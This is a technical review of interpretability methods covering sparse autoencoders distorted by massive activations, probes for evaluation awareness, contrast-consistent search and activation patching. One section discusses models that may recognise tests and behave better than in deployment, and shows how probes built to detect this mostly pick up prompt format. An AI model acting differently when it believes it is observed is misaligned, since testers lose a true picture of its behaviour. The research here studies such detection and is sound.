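Language models produce attention sinks with the help of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Early layers write these values, which persist through the middle of the network. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports unusually large activations at 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 and 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

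A few tokens can account for nearly all the variance in activations, because variance depends on squared distances from the mean. Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 100 along some direction and the rest have 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. If everything else in the activation has a total variance of 1, this direction accounts for 99% of the variance.

The first principal component (PC1) of a model's activations is the direction along which they vary most. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of ten language models, PC1 accounts for between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. Training produces this dominance. PC1 accounts for over 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160M but 4–5% in untrained copies, so an untrained network can't serve as a baseline for massive activations.

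Explained variance, the usual score for a sparse autoencoder, becomes misleading when one direction dominates. Let w be PC1's share of the variance, U₁ the fraction of PC1's variance that the autoencoder fails to explain, and U_rest the fraction it fails to explain in all other directions. The total unexplained fraction is

U = w U₁ + (1 − w) U_rest.

The autoencoder reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. For Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w is 0.00112 and U_rest is 0.330, which gives U ≈ 0.00037. The autoencoder explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

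| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Judged by the total, the autoencoder for Qwen looks by far the best of the five, but outside PC1 it is the worst.

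### Why each training run rebuilds PC1 differently

Delisle and Tan trained several TopK autoencoders on each model, each keeping only the 64 largest feature activations at each token. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They ranked the features by importance, meaning how much the language model's loss rises when they set a feature to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of a feature from another run.

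In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, the most important features recurred less reliably than features picked at random. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 random features.

A little geometry explains why. Let v be the PC1 direction and u any direction at right angles to it, and take two features with directions

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u,

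d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u.

When both are equally active, their u parts cancel, so for any size a,

a v = (a / (2 cos θ)) (d₊ + d₋).

This works for every u and every angle θ below 90 degrees. The TopK loss measures only reconstruction error, so it gives no reason to choose one such pair over another, or over a single feature along v. With θ = 60° and a = 100, each feature has an activation of 100. If another run replaces u with a direction at right angles to both v and u, its features have a similarity of only cos² 60° = 0.25 with those of the first run, so none match.

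The same geometry explains why these features rank so high. Setting d₊ to zero leaves 100 d₋, which is 50 along v and −86.6 along u. The original activation had nothing along u, so the language model receives a large error in an arbitrary direction. To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that lies outside PC1. In four models, this reproduced 88–100% of the average rise in loss from removing the whole feature. A high rank in these models therefore mostly reflects cancellation between features and is weak evidence of what the language model does with any one of them.

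Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. Each autoencoder has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of them recur in another run. Tiles also use up capacity. On tokens with massive activations, GPT-2's autoencoder uses about 63 of its 64 active features for directions aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for the rest of the activation.

### Removing the direction and adding it back

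Delisle and Tan's repair, which they call a bypass, takes PC1 out before the autoencoder sees the activation. For an activation x with training mean μ, they compute one number and subtract the corresponding component:

s = v · (x − μ),

x_rest = x − μ − s v.

They train the autoencoder on x_rest. Before passing the reconstruction to the next layer of the language model, they add back what they removed:

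x̂ = μ + SAE(x_rest) + s v.

This is closer to ChromBPNet than the token lookup table is, because the direction v stays fixed while the features train. But Delisle and Tan estimate v from ordinary activations, not from an equivalent of closed chromatin, so removing v also removes anything else that lies along it.

In some models, the removed component, PC1, includes information about position. A linear regression on GPT-2's whole activation predicts the logarithm of a token's position with an R² of 0.99 (a perfect prediction would score 1), but removing PC1 lowers the R² to 0.83. For Gemma-2-9B it falls from 0.97 to 0.68, and for Qwen-2.5-7B only from 0.96 to 0.95. But on four tasks about sentiment, emotion and news topics, removing PC1 changed the average accuracy of probes on the whole activation by less than 0.2 points in every model. PC1 can therefore be nuisance for a claim about sentiment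 even in a model where it is signal for a claim about position.

The bypass made important features much more reproducible. In the seven models where the top 50 features had been less reproducible than the average feature, the share of these that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The table includes four of these models and Gemma-2-9B, which did not have the problem.

| Features shared across seeds | Top 50, ordinary | Top 50, bypass | All features, ordinary | All features, bypass |
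|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 58.1% | 60.6% |

Reconstruction also improved, but the gain was large only in Qwen, where the unexplained variance outside PC1 fell by 33.9% and the extra loss from replacing activations with reconstructions fell by 44%. In the other models tested, they fell by 0.8–4.9% and 0.6–10.6%, respectively. The bypass has a small advantage here because it stores s in addition to the 64 features. When Delisle and Tan cut it to 63 features, it kept 99% of the gain in Qwen and 68–80% in three other models.

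### Where the improvement stops

The bypass had little effect on the dictionary as a whole. Sharing across all features stayed between 44% and 68%, as expected if only about 1% of the features are tiles. Massive activations therefore explain why the top of the ranking was unstable, but not why so many ordinary features fail to recur.

Sparse probing results hardly changed either. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 selected features for the same four tasks, and the bypass changed average accuracy by less than one point in every model. This isn't surprising, because PC1 has little to do with sentiment or topic.

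The bypass improved steering in some models but not others. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 and copied their values from a sentence with, say, a plural subject into the matching sentence with a singular one. They counted the edit as a success if the model switched from "is" to "are" and if copying from a sentence where only another noun had changed had no effect. The bypass raised the success rate from zero with the ordinary ranking to 7% in GPT-2, 38% in Pythia-1.4B and 2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The edit never worked in Pythia-160M, and in Gemma-2-2B it worked about 64% of the time with or without the bypass.

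Automated interpretability scores for the 100 most important features rose in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The fall in Llama may simply reflect how easy it is to describe a feature that activates only on the first token.

The instability also depends on how researchers remove a feature. Delisle and Tan tried replacing each active feature's value with another of its non-zero values instead of setting it to zero. With this method and no bypass, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features were shared, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's were. In GPT-2, much of the instability seems to come from combining massive activations with zero-ablation.

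### Simpler remedies

The first thing to try is leaving out the first token. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces PC1's share of the variance from about 97% to 3–4%. Ranking GPT-2's features by their effect on later tokens alone raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70%, with no retraining. But in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, massive activations also occur at other tokens, and PC1 still accounts for 92% and 99.7% of the variance.

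Another remedy is to penalise the total size of the feature activations. In the example above, the pair d₊ and d₋ needs a total activation of 200 to produce 100 v, while one feature along v needs only 100, so the pair incurs a larger penalty. In GPT-2, a suitable penalty raised top-50 sharing from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%.

Older autoencoders had such a penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with TopK, partly because the penalty shrinks every activation towards zero. That reason was sound, but the change also removed something that had discouraged tiling.

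The penalty makes features more reproducible but doesn't separate PC1 from them. With the penalty, 73% of GPT-2's top 50 features were still partly aligned with PC1, and the number of partly aligned features in the dictionary rose from 65 to about 1,300. The penalty's strength also has to be chosen carefully. In another GPT-2 experiment with somewhat different training settings, the same nominal penalty left the autoencoder with almost no active features. In Pythia-1.4B, a very strong penalty gave 98% sharing but left 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, so high sharing doesn't by itself show that an autoencoder is good.

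Researchers can also change the activations before training. Gao and colleagues centre each activation and scale it to length one, so that a massive activation counts no more than any other. For one of their GPT-2 autoencoders, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on the scaled ones. Researchers can instead drop tokens with very large activations from the training data, or use whitening, which rescales the directions so that their variances are more nearly equal. Delisle and Tan tried all three methods with a similar budget, and converted the reconstructions back to the original scale before measuring the error.

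| Unexplained variance outside PC1 | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.7% | 32.3% |
| Bypass, 63 features plus PC1 | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| Centring and scaling | 13.8% | 47.4% |
| Dropping large activations from training | 7,687% | 25,329% |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 19.6% |

The very large errors in the fourth row come from tokens that were left out of the autoencoder's training. On GPT-2's ordinary tokens, that autoencoder did as well as the bypass, so leaving out the massive activations is reasonable for someone who will never apply the autoencoder to them. Whitening matches the bypass outside PC1 but reconstructs PC1 less accurately, and in Qwen it raised the total error to 2.4 times its ordinary value.

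For an autoencoder that already exists, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This removes 0.7–3.9% of the active features. Of the 50 most important features that remain, 77.5–96% recur across seeds, about as many as with the bypass. The exclusion takes almost no extra work, and it steered GPT-2 and Qwen slightly better than the bypass did. But it doesn't change the reconstruction, and it can remove a meaningful feature that leans only slightly towards PC1, because a squared similarity of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees.

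No correction is needed where PC1 doesn't dominate. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recur without correction.

### Does the model use what is removed?

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating dense features, which activate on more than 10% of tokens, as junk. Researchers have often suspected that these features are side effects of training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of an autoencoder's dense features from the activations of a late layer of Gemma-2-2B, then trained a new autoencoder on the result. The new one learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, dense features appeared as before. The density therefore comes from the language model's activations.

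Some of these features track position. Sun and colleagues looked for dense features whose strength correlated with the distance from the start of the text, the last newline or the last full stop, with an absolute rank correlation above 0.4. Features that track position in the sentence or paragraph appear mainly before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appear throughout the model. The paragraph features they examined did not respond to newlines inserted only for formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks. Song and Zhong's pos(t) depends on the distance from the start of the text, so subtracting it would leave most of the information about position in sentences and paragraphs.

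A correlation doesn't show that the model uses these features. Sun and colleagues intervened on other kinds of dense feature, and found for example that ablating one of them changed how uncertain the model's predictions were, but they did not run such a test on the position features. They also explain fewer than half of all dense features. Dong and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that models use position, though it concerns position in the text, not in the sentence.

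There is strong evidence that the model uses PC1 itself. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the overall average, and then with the average for that token's position.

| Prediction loss | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
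| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

Erasing the variation in PC1 does serious damage, most of all in Qwen. In GPT-2 and Llama, a table with one number per position repairs almost all of the damage, so a bias model given only the position could supply what the language model uses from PC1. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen, PC1 also depends on which tokens the text contains, so such a table would not be enough.

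Separating PC1 from the features and then adding it back answers the part of the objection about the model's behaviour. Later layers still receive the massive activations, so the attention sinks can keep working, and the model predicts better with this reconstruction than with an ordinary autoencoder's.

It doesn't resolve the part about explanation. If a behaviour depends on an attention sink, an account that lists only the autoencoder's features omits one of the behaviour's causes, and so does a circuit built from those features. But the bypass makes the missing part easy to report, because it is a single number per token that an investigator can plot or change like any feature.

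## Should prompt format be modelled or varied?

Song and Zhong could average activations by position because every token has a known position, and Delisle and Tan could remove PC1 because it is a single direction. Prompt format has neither advantage, since it covers both layout, such as lettered answer options, and wording, such as a scene-setting opening sentence, and nobody has a complete list of the ways two prompts can differ.

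Format causes the most trouble when it varies with the property a probe is meant to detect. Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, are a clear example. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in deployment (ordinary use), which would mislead the people running the test. Researchers therefore look for this recognition in the model's activations, usually by finding a direction that separates evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. But the evaluation prompts tend to come from benchmarks, which have rigid layouts, and the deployment prompts from chats.

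### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested what such a probe detects by crossing two contexts, evaluation and deployment, with two formats, benchmark and casual. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The casual evaluation prompts were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. To make deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

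The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and chats, as in earlier work, while the paired probe was trained on all four groups. Both used activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of each group that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
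| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format in every row. The results were almost the same at every layer Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31.

Suppose, for example, that evaluation adds 1 along one direction in the activations and benchmark format adds 3 along a perpendicular direction. The average benchmark question then differs from the average chat by (1, 3). A probe that scores prompts along that difference gives 10 to a benchmark question, 0 to a chat, 9 to a chat in benchmark format and 1 to a casual evaluation prompt. With a threshold of 5, it misclassifies the last two. If all four groups contribute equally, the format terms cancel and the difference between evaluation and non-evaluation prompts is (1, 0).

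Devbunova also checked simpler explanations. The chats were originally shorter than the benchmark questions (a median of 113 characters against 248), so Devbunova sampled chats to match the benchmark lengths. When the chats were rewritten in a formal, academic tone with the same layout, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation, so it responds to layout rather than formality. DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in an answer in the first multiple-choice rewrites, and removing those answers raised the share labelled as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

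### Context or corpus?

In the paired design, both deployment groups come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does, so a probe that recognised ShareGPT's content would get the same scores. Devbunova tested the probe on a held-out 20% of the prompts, but these come from the same collections as the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the paired design recovers "a genuine context signal", as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) says it does.

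The perfect score on MuTual makes this more suspicious. These prompts contain only the first line of a dialogue, without the question that follows it, so little in them suggests a test, and Devbunova calls this group an approximation. A probe for evaluation awareness should have done worst on them, but one that detected the source would have classified them easily. They are also shorter than the other prompts, because only the two groups used to train the standard probe were matched for length.

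Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, as evaluation. These prompts belong to evaluations but read like users' requests, so the probes may have learned the corpus, or the model may not recognise these prompts as tests.

A better design would rewrite the benchmark questions as casual messages, so that each context had the same content in both formats, and then test the probe on collections it was not trained on. The probe could still learn the difference between what benchmark authors and chatbot users ask about.

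Another option is to take the labels from the model's own reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains six of its ten probes this way. The positive examples are sentences in which a model first mentions that it may be facing an evaluation or a test question. All the reasoning comes from the same eight benchmarks, so the probes can't separate the classes by whether the text comes from a benchmark. They could still learn to detect words like "test".

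The standard probe's 94.5% is also not obviously an error. Lettered answer options are good evidence of a test, and a model that distinguishes tests from ordinary use may well rely on them. Devbunova's labels record where each prompt came from, not what the model recognised. Format is therefore a nuisance if we want to claim that a probe detects evaluation in any format, but perhaps not if we want to describe what the model treats as a test.

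### One task in 36 framings

Researchers can keep the task the same and add text that says whether it is a test, which avoids comparing benchmarks with chats. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts with openings such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". In each of six models, the direction derived from these pairs separated an honesty benchmark from real chats with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) above 0.7 at the best layer.

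The probe's scores correlated only weakly with a judge model's ratings of evaluation awareness in the models' outputs, with correlations staying below 0.19. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the evaluation side of the direction, the average rating rose by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So the direction can affect the output, but a direction built from the word "evaluator" might make a model write about evaluators even if the model doesn't normally use it to recognise tests.

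Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the choice of framing matters. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as deployment, and put exactly the same task text inside each. Pairing every evaluation framing with every deployment framing gives 36 directions, each the difference between two average activations. The score for a direction is

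score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|,

where the AUROC measures how well the direction separates 400 other prompts. A score of 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect.

The table shows scores for four Qwen2.5 models, with sizes in billions of parameters. Every row uses the same evaluation framing, a supervised trial with an oversight team watching.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
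|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one using the third would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. The trends were fairly stable, although correlations over four points are usually very noisy. When Noël split the test prompts into halves, the 36 slopes from one half correlated at 0.78 with those from the other. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also showed both positive and negative trends.

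Published studies have disagreed in the same way. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported a correlation of +0.60 with model size, while Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found a negative relationship. Both results fall within the range Noël obtained by changing the framing. The two studies also used largely different models, so framing may not be the whole explanation.

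Noël then divided the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores among its sources. Only 0.8% came from consistent differences between models, compared with 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. Much of the rest came from interactions between model and framing, meaning that different framings rank the models differently. In an analysis that also varied small processing choices, such as which tokens to leave out of the average, those choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

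The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, including pairs that shared one framing. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in direction to a component common to all the framings, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. Two directions that share neither framing should therefore have a similarity of about 0.27.

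Some of this variation may be meaningful. An agentic task and a private chat are different situations, and a model could have separate representations of being watched, being graded and talking to a real person. "Evaluation" may be too vague a concept to have a single direction. Whether or not the variation is meaningful, scores from one framing can't support a comparison between models.

### What a content-free direction scores

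The prompts Noël used for scoring come from the Situational Awareness Dataset, in which the evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real users' requests. A classifier that only counts words separates the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, so any direction that responds to format could score well.

To find out how well, Noël built directions with no information about evaluation, starting from the prompt pairs behind Manek's published scores. If a_i and b_i are the activations for the two prompts in pair i, the original direction is the average of a_i − b_i. The control is

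d(s) = (1/n) Σ_i s_i (a_i − b_i),

where each s_i is +1 or −1 at random. The random signs remove the consistent difference between evaluation and deployment but keep the same prompts, the same averaging and the same choice of the best layer.

The released code contains two ways of presenting the prompts and doesn't record which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both on four models. Across these eight combinations, the average score of the content-free directions ranged from 70% to 116% of the published score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one presentation and 0.203 with the other. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211, and the averages were 0.148 and 0.206. The published score was at least two standard deviations above the content-free average in only three of the eight combinations.

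A meaningless direction can score this well partly because the score uses the best of 24 to 36 layers and ignores the direction's sign. The two classes also differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction separates them slightly in most layers, with an AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer.

A real evaluation direction and an arbitrary one could separate many of the same prompts, so format didn't necessarily produce 70% or more of each published score. The control is the minimum a score has to exceed to count as evidence. Subtracting it doesn't fix the measurement. In an analysis of seven models, expressing each score relative to its control raised the share of variance due to the model from 4.6% to 23.8%. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below their controls on average, so some of the newly reliable differences between models were in how far an evaluation direction scored below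 an arbitrary one.

Chaudhary and colleagues' result held up better. When Noël subtracted a baseline that accounts only for choosing the best layer, the correlation with size fell from +0.60 to +0.56. Noël didn't run the stronger sign-flip control on those models.

### Subtraction in contrast-consistent search

Researchers who probe activations for truth have subtracted a format effect since 2022. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without labels. CCS adds "Yes" to one copy of a yes-or-no question and "No" to another. The most obvious difference between the copies is the added word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" copy and the average "No" activation from every "No" copy. It does this separately for each prompt template, with about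 nine templates per dataset.

The probe then assigns each copy a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training lowers

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. Its accuracy also varied less between templates, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1.

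To see what the subtraction removes, write the two activations for question i as

x_i⁺ = c_i + (a + t_i v + h_i u),

x_i⁻ = c_i − (a + t_i v + h_i u).

Here c_i is everything the two copies share, and a is the effect of the added word. The number t_i is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is, and v is the truth direction. Finally, h_i is +1 or −1 for some other property of the prompt, and u is the part of its effect that reverses with the added word. If both properties are evenly balanced, the average "Yes" activation is c̄ + a and the average "No" activation is c̄ − a. After subtraction, the two copies differ by

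2 (t_i v + h_i u).

The added word's effect a is gone, but the other property's effect remains because it averages to zero over the dataset. If u is twice as long as v, it produces four times as much variance, and a method that selects the largest difference will find h_i instead of truth. A property that affected both copies equally would be part of c_i and cancel, just as a shared effect cancels between the two ends of a nucleosome.

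Farquhar, Varma and colleagues demonstrated this failure in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and two other unsupervised methods identified the review's sentiment with 50% accuracy, which is chance. Many CCS runs instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included a character's opinion of the review, the methods found the opinion. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the information about sentiment was still present.

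Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the loss can't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe that sets p⁺ to 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, with p⁻ = 1 − p⁺, has a loss of zero. What CCS finds therefore depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to remove such properties without specifying them. They average the two activations for each question, which cancels the truth term, and cluster the questions by these averages. Within each cluster, they then subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" activations and the average "No" activation from the "No" activations. If one cluster contains the "Banana" prompts and another the "Shed" prompts, h_i is constant within each, so the subtraction removes u along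 with a. In Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 on prompts with random words, and from 0.56 to 0.77 on prompts with a character's opinion. Accuracy still depended on the template's instructions about as much as before.

The improvement from clustering has not carried over to a harder test. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one answer at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy, and clustering did not appreciably help. Most methods lost less than 5 points with unusual punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense, presumably because these properties are less prominent. CCS also has trouble without added distractions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive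 Eigenproblems* (2025) trained it on nine datasets from 30 random starts each and found that it did not reliably reach a good solution on all of them.

Subtraction can also remove the truth signal. If "Yes" is correct for every question in the training set, t_i is always +1 and the average "Yes" activation includes v, so subtracting the average removes v. As this predicts, CCS did much worse when Canavan and colleagues trained it on correct maths solutions alone than when they used a balanced set. Training on incorrect solutions alone should have been just as harmful, but CCS did as well as with the balanced set or better, which the simple formula doesn't explain.

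### Choosing between the remedies

Subtracting an average for each format requires that the researcher know the formats in advance, that their effects be additive, and that each format contain a similar mix of labels. Clustering relaxes the first requirement, when it works. Ordinary data on evaluation awareness don't meet the third requirement at all, because all the prompts in benchmark format are evaluations. Subtracting that format's average would also remove the signal that distinguishes evaluations.

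A frozen bias model has the same problem. Word counts alone almost separate the classes, so a bias model trained on surface form would leave the probe very little to learn, as in He, Zha and Wang's example of a planted clue.

| Remedy | Nuisance known in advance? | Effect must be additive? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract an average for each format | Yes | Yes | Interactions remain, or the signal goes too |
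| Balance format across labels | Yes | No | An unlisted nuisance still predicts the label |
| Average over many formats | No | No | A nuisance common to all the formats remains |

Balancing works even if format and context interact, because format alone no longer predicts the label. A linear probe still needs one direction that works in every format. Matched prompts serve a similar purpose in circuit research. But researchers can only balance factors they have thought of, and Devbunova's paired design balanced layout but not the corpus.

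Averaging over framings suits evaluation awareness better, because nobody can list every relevant difference in wording. Noël calculates how reliably an average over k framings and n blocks of test prompts would rank the models:

reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf / k + σ²_mt / n + σ²_r / kn).

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mf and σ²_mt are the interactions of model with framing and with test prompts, and σ²_r is the remaining variance. A value of 1 would be perfect, and one framing with one block of prompts gives 0.018 for Qwen2.5. Adding unlimited test prompts to a single framing raises this only to 0.021, whereas adding unlimited framings with the test prompts fixed raises it to 0.54. Reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take about nine framings if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. With the variance that Noël measured for Qwen2.5, no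 number of framings would reach that standard, while ten would be enough for OLMo-2.

Averaging the directions themselves should help too. Based on Noël's variance shares, the common component makes up about 27% of the squared length of a single direction, and about 70% of the squared length of the average of all 36.

Averaging keeps anything that all the framings share, so that component isn't necessarily evaluation awareness. All three deployment framings in the table above include a statement that nobody is grading or reviewing the model's work. A direction that responded to that statement would survive the averaging, so a good set of framings should include some that describe ordinary use without mentioning grading.

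## What do matched prompts and ablation baselines remove from a circuit?

Circuit researchers usually study behaviours narrower than evaluation awareness, so they can write pairs of prompts that differ in a single fact. Like the format-balanced probes, these pairs hold the format constant and vary only the property of interest.

The most studied behaviour of this kind is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the name that appears only once. In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The usual score is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". This subtraction already removes anything that raises both logits equally, such as context that makes any name more likely to come next.

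### Changing one fact

To test a component by activation patching, researchers run the model on a clean prompt and an altered one, and save the activations. They then rerun one prompt, replace the component's activation with the one saved from the other prompt, and measure how the logit difference changes. For IOI, the altered prompt often keeps the template but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

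Suppose the component's activation is s + d on the clean prompt and s + d′ on the altered one, where s depends only on what the two prompts share. Replacing the clean activation with the altered one changes it by d′ − d, because s cancels. If the component also represents the sentence's grammar or the word "store", that part stays the same and can't affect the result.

The choice of altered prompt therefore determines what cancels. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares several ways to alter a prompt in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives something away. The first two rows below are based on its examples.

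| Names in the altered prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What cancels |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, then Mary | The answer, and whether it was named first or second | The order of the two names |
| Mary and John, then Mary | The answer | The answer's position |
| Three unrelated names | The names, and whether one is repeated | The template |

The guide recommends small changes to a prompt for exploring what a component does, and prompts that vary everything in the hypothesised circuit for confirming that circuit. Researchers can also add random noise to a prompt's token embeddings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) instead recommends replacing one token with a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum", because noise can produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

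A closely matched prompt can remove part of the mechanism along with the template. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-2's heads using two kinds of altered prompt. When the altered prompt used unrelated names, one of the circuit's induction heads, which help the model detect that a name has occurred before, ranked second. When it only swapped the two names, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26, presumably because both prompts then repeat a name in the same place, so the repetition signal cancels when they are compared.

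### Where an interaction goes

Subtraction also has to assign any effect that depends on two causes acting together. Suppose a sentence about buying flowers favours "Mary" over "John" by 2.0 whichever names it contains, and the names in the clean prompt add 1.5. The model also uses the names more in this template than in others, which adds an interaction of 0.5. The logit differences are then as follows.

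| | Without the clean names | With the clean names |
|---|---|---|
| Without the template | 0 | 1.5 |
| With the template | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The clean prompt scores 4.0 and the altered prompt 2.0, so the contrast is 2.0. This includes 1.5 from the names alone and the full 0.5 from their interaction with the template. We can't tell from the two scores alone that a quarter of the contrast depends on the template.

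A separately fitted template model would not solve this. If it were trained only on prompts with unrelated names and then frozen, it would predict 2.0, and the remainder model would have to learn the other 2.0, including the interaction. ChromBPNet has the same problem when a protein changes where the enzyme cuts by bending the DNA.

The result also depends on the template model's training data. If half its prompts had the clean names, it would predict the average, 3.0, leaving +1.0 for the clean prompt and −1.0 for the altered one. The contrast would still be 2.0, but someone who looked only at the altered prompt would see false evidence against "Mary". If the template model were trained only on clean prompts, it would predict 4.0 and leave nothing to interpret, like a bias model that has learned a protein's footprint. Matched prompts avoid both errors because the altered prompt measures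 the background directly. But to separate the 0.5, a researcher would have to measure the effect of the names without the template.

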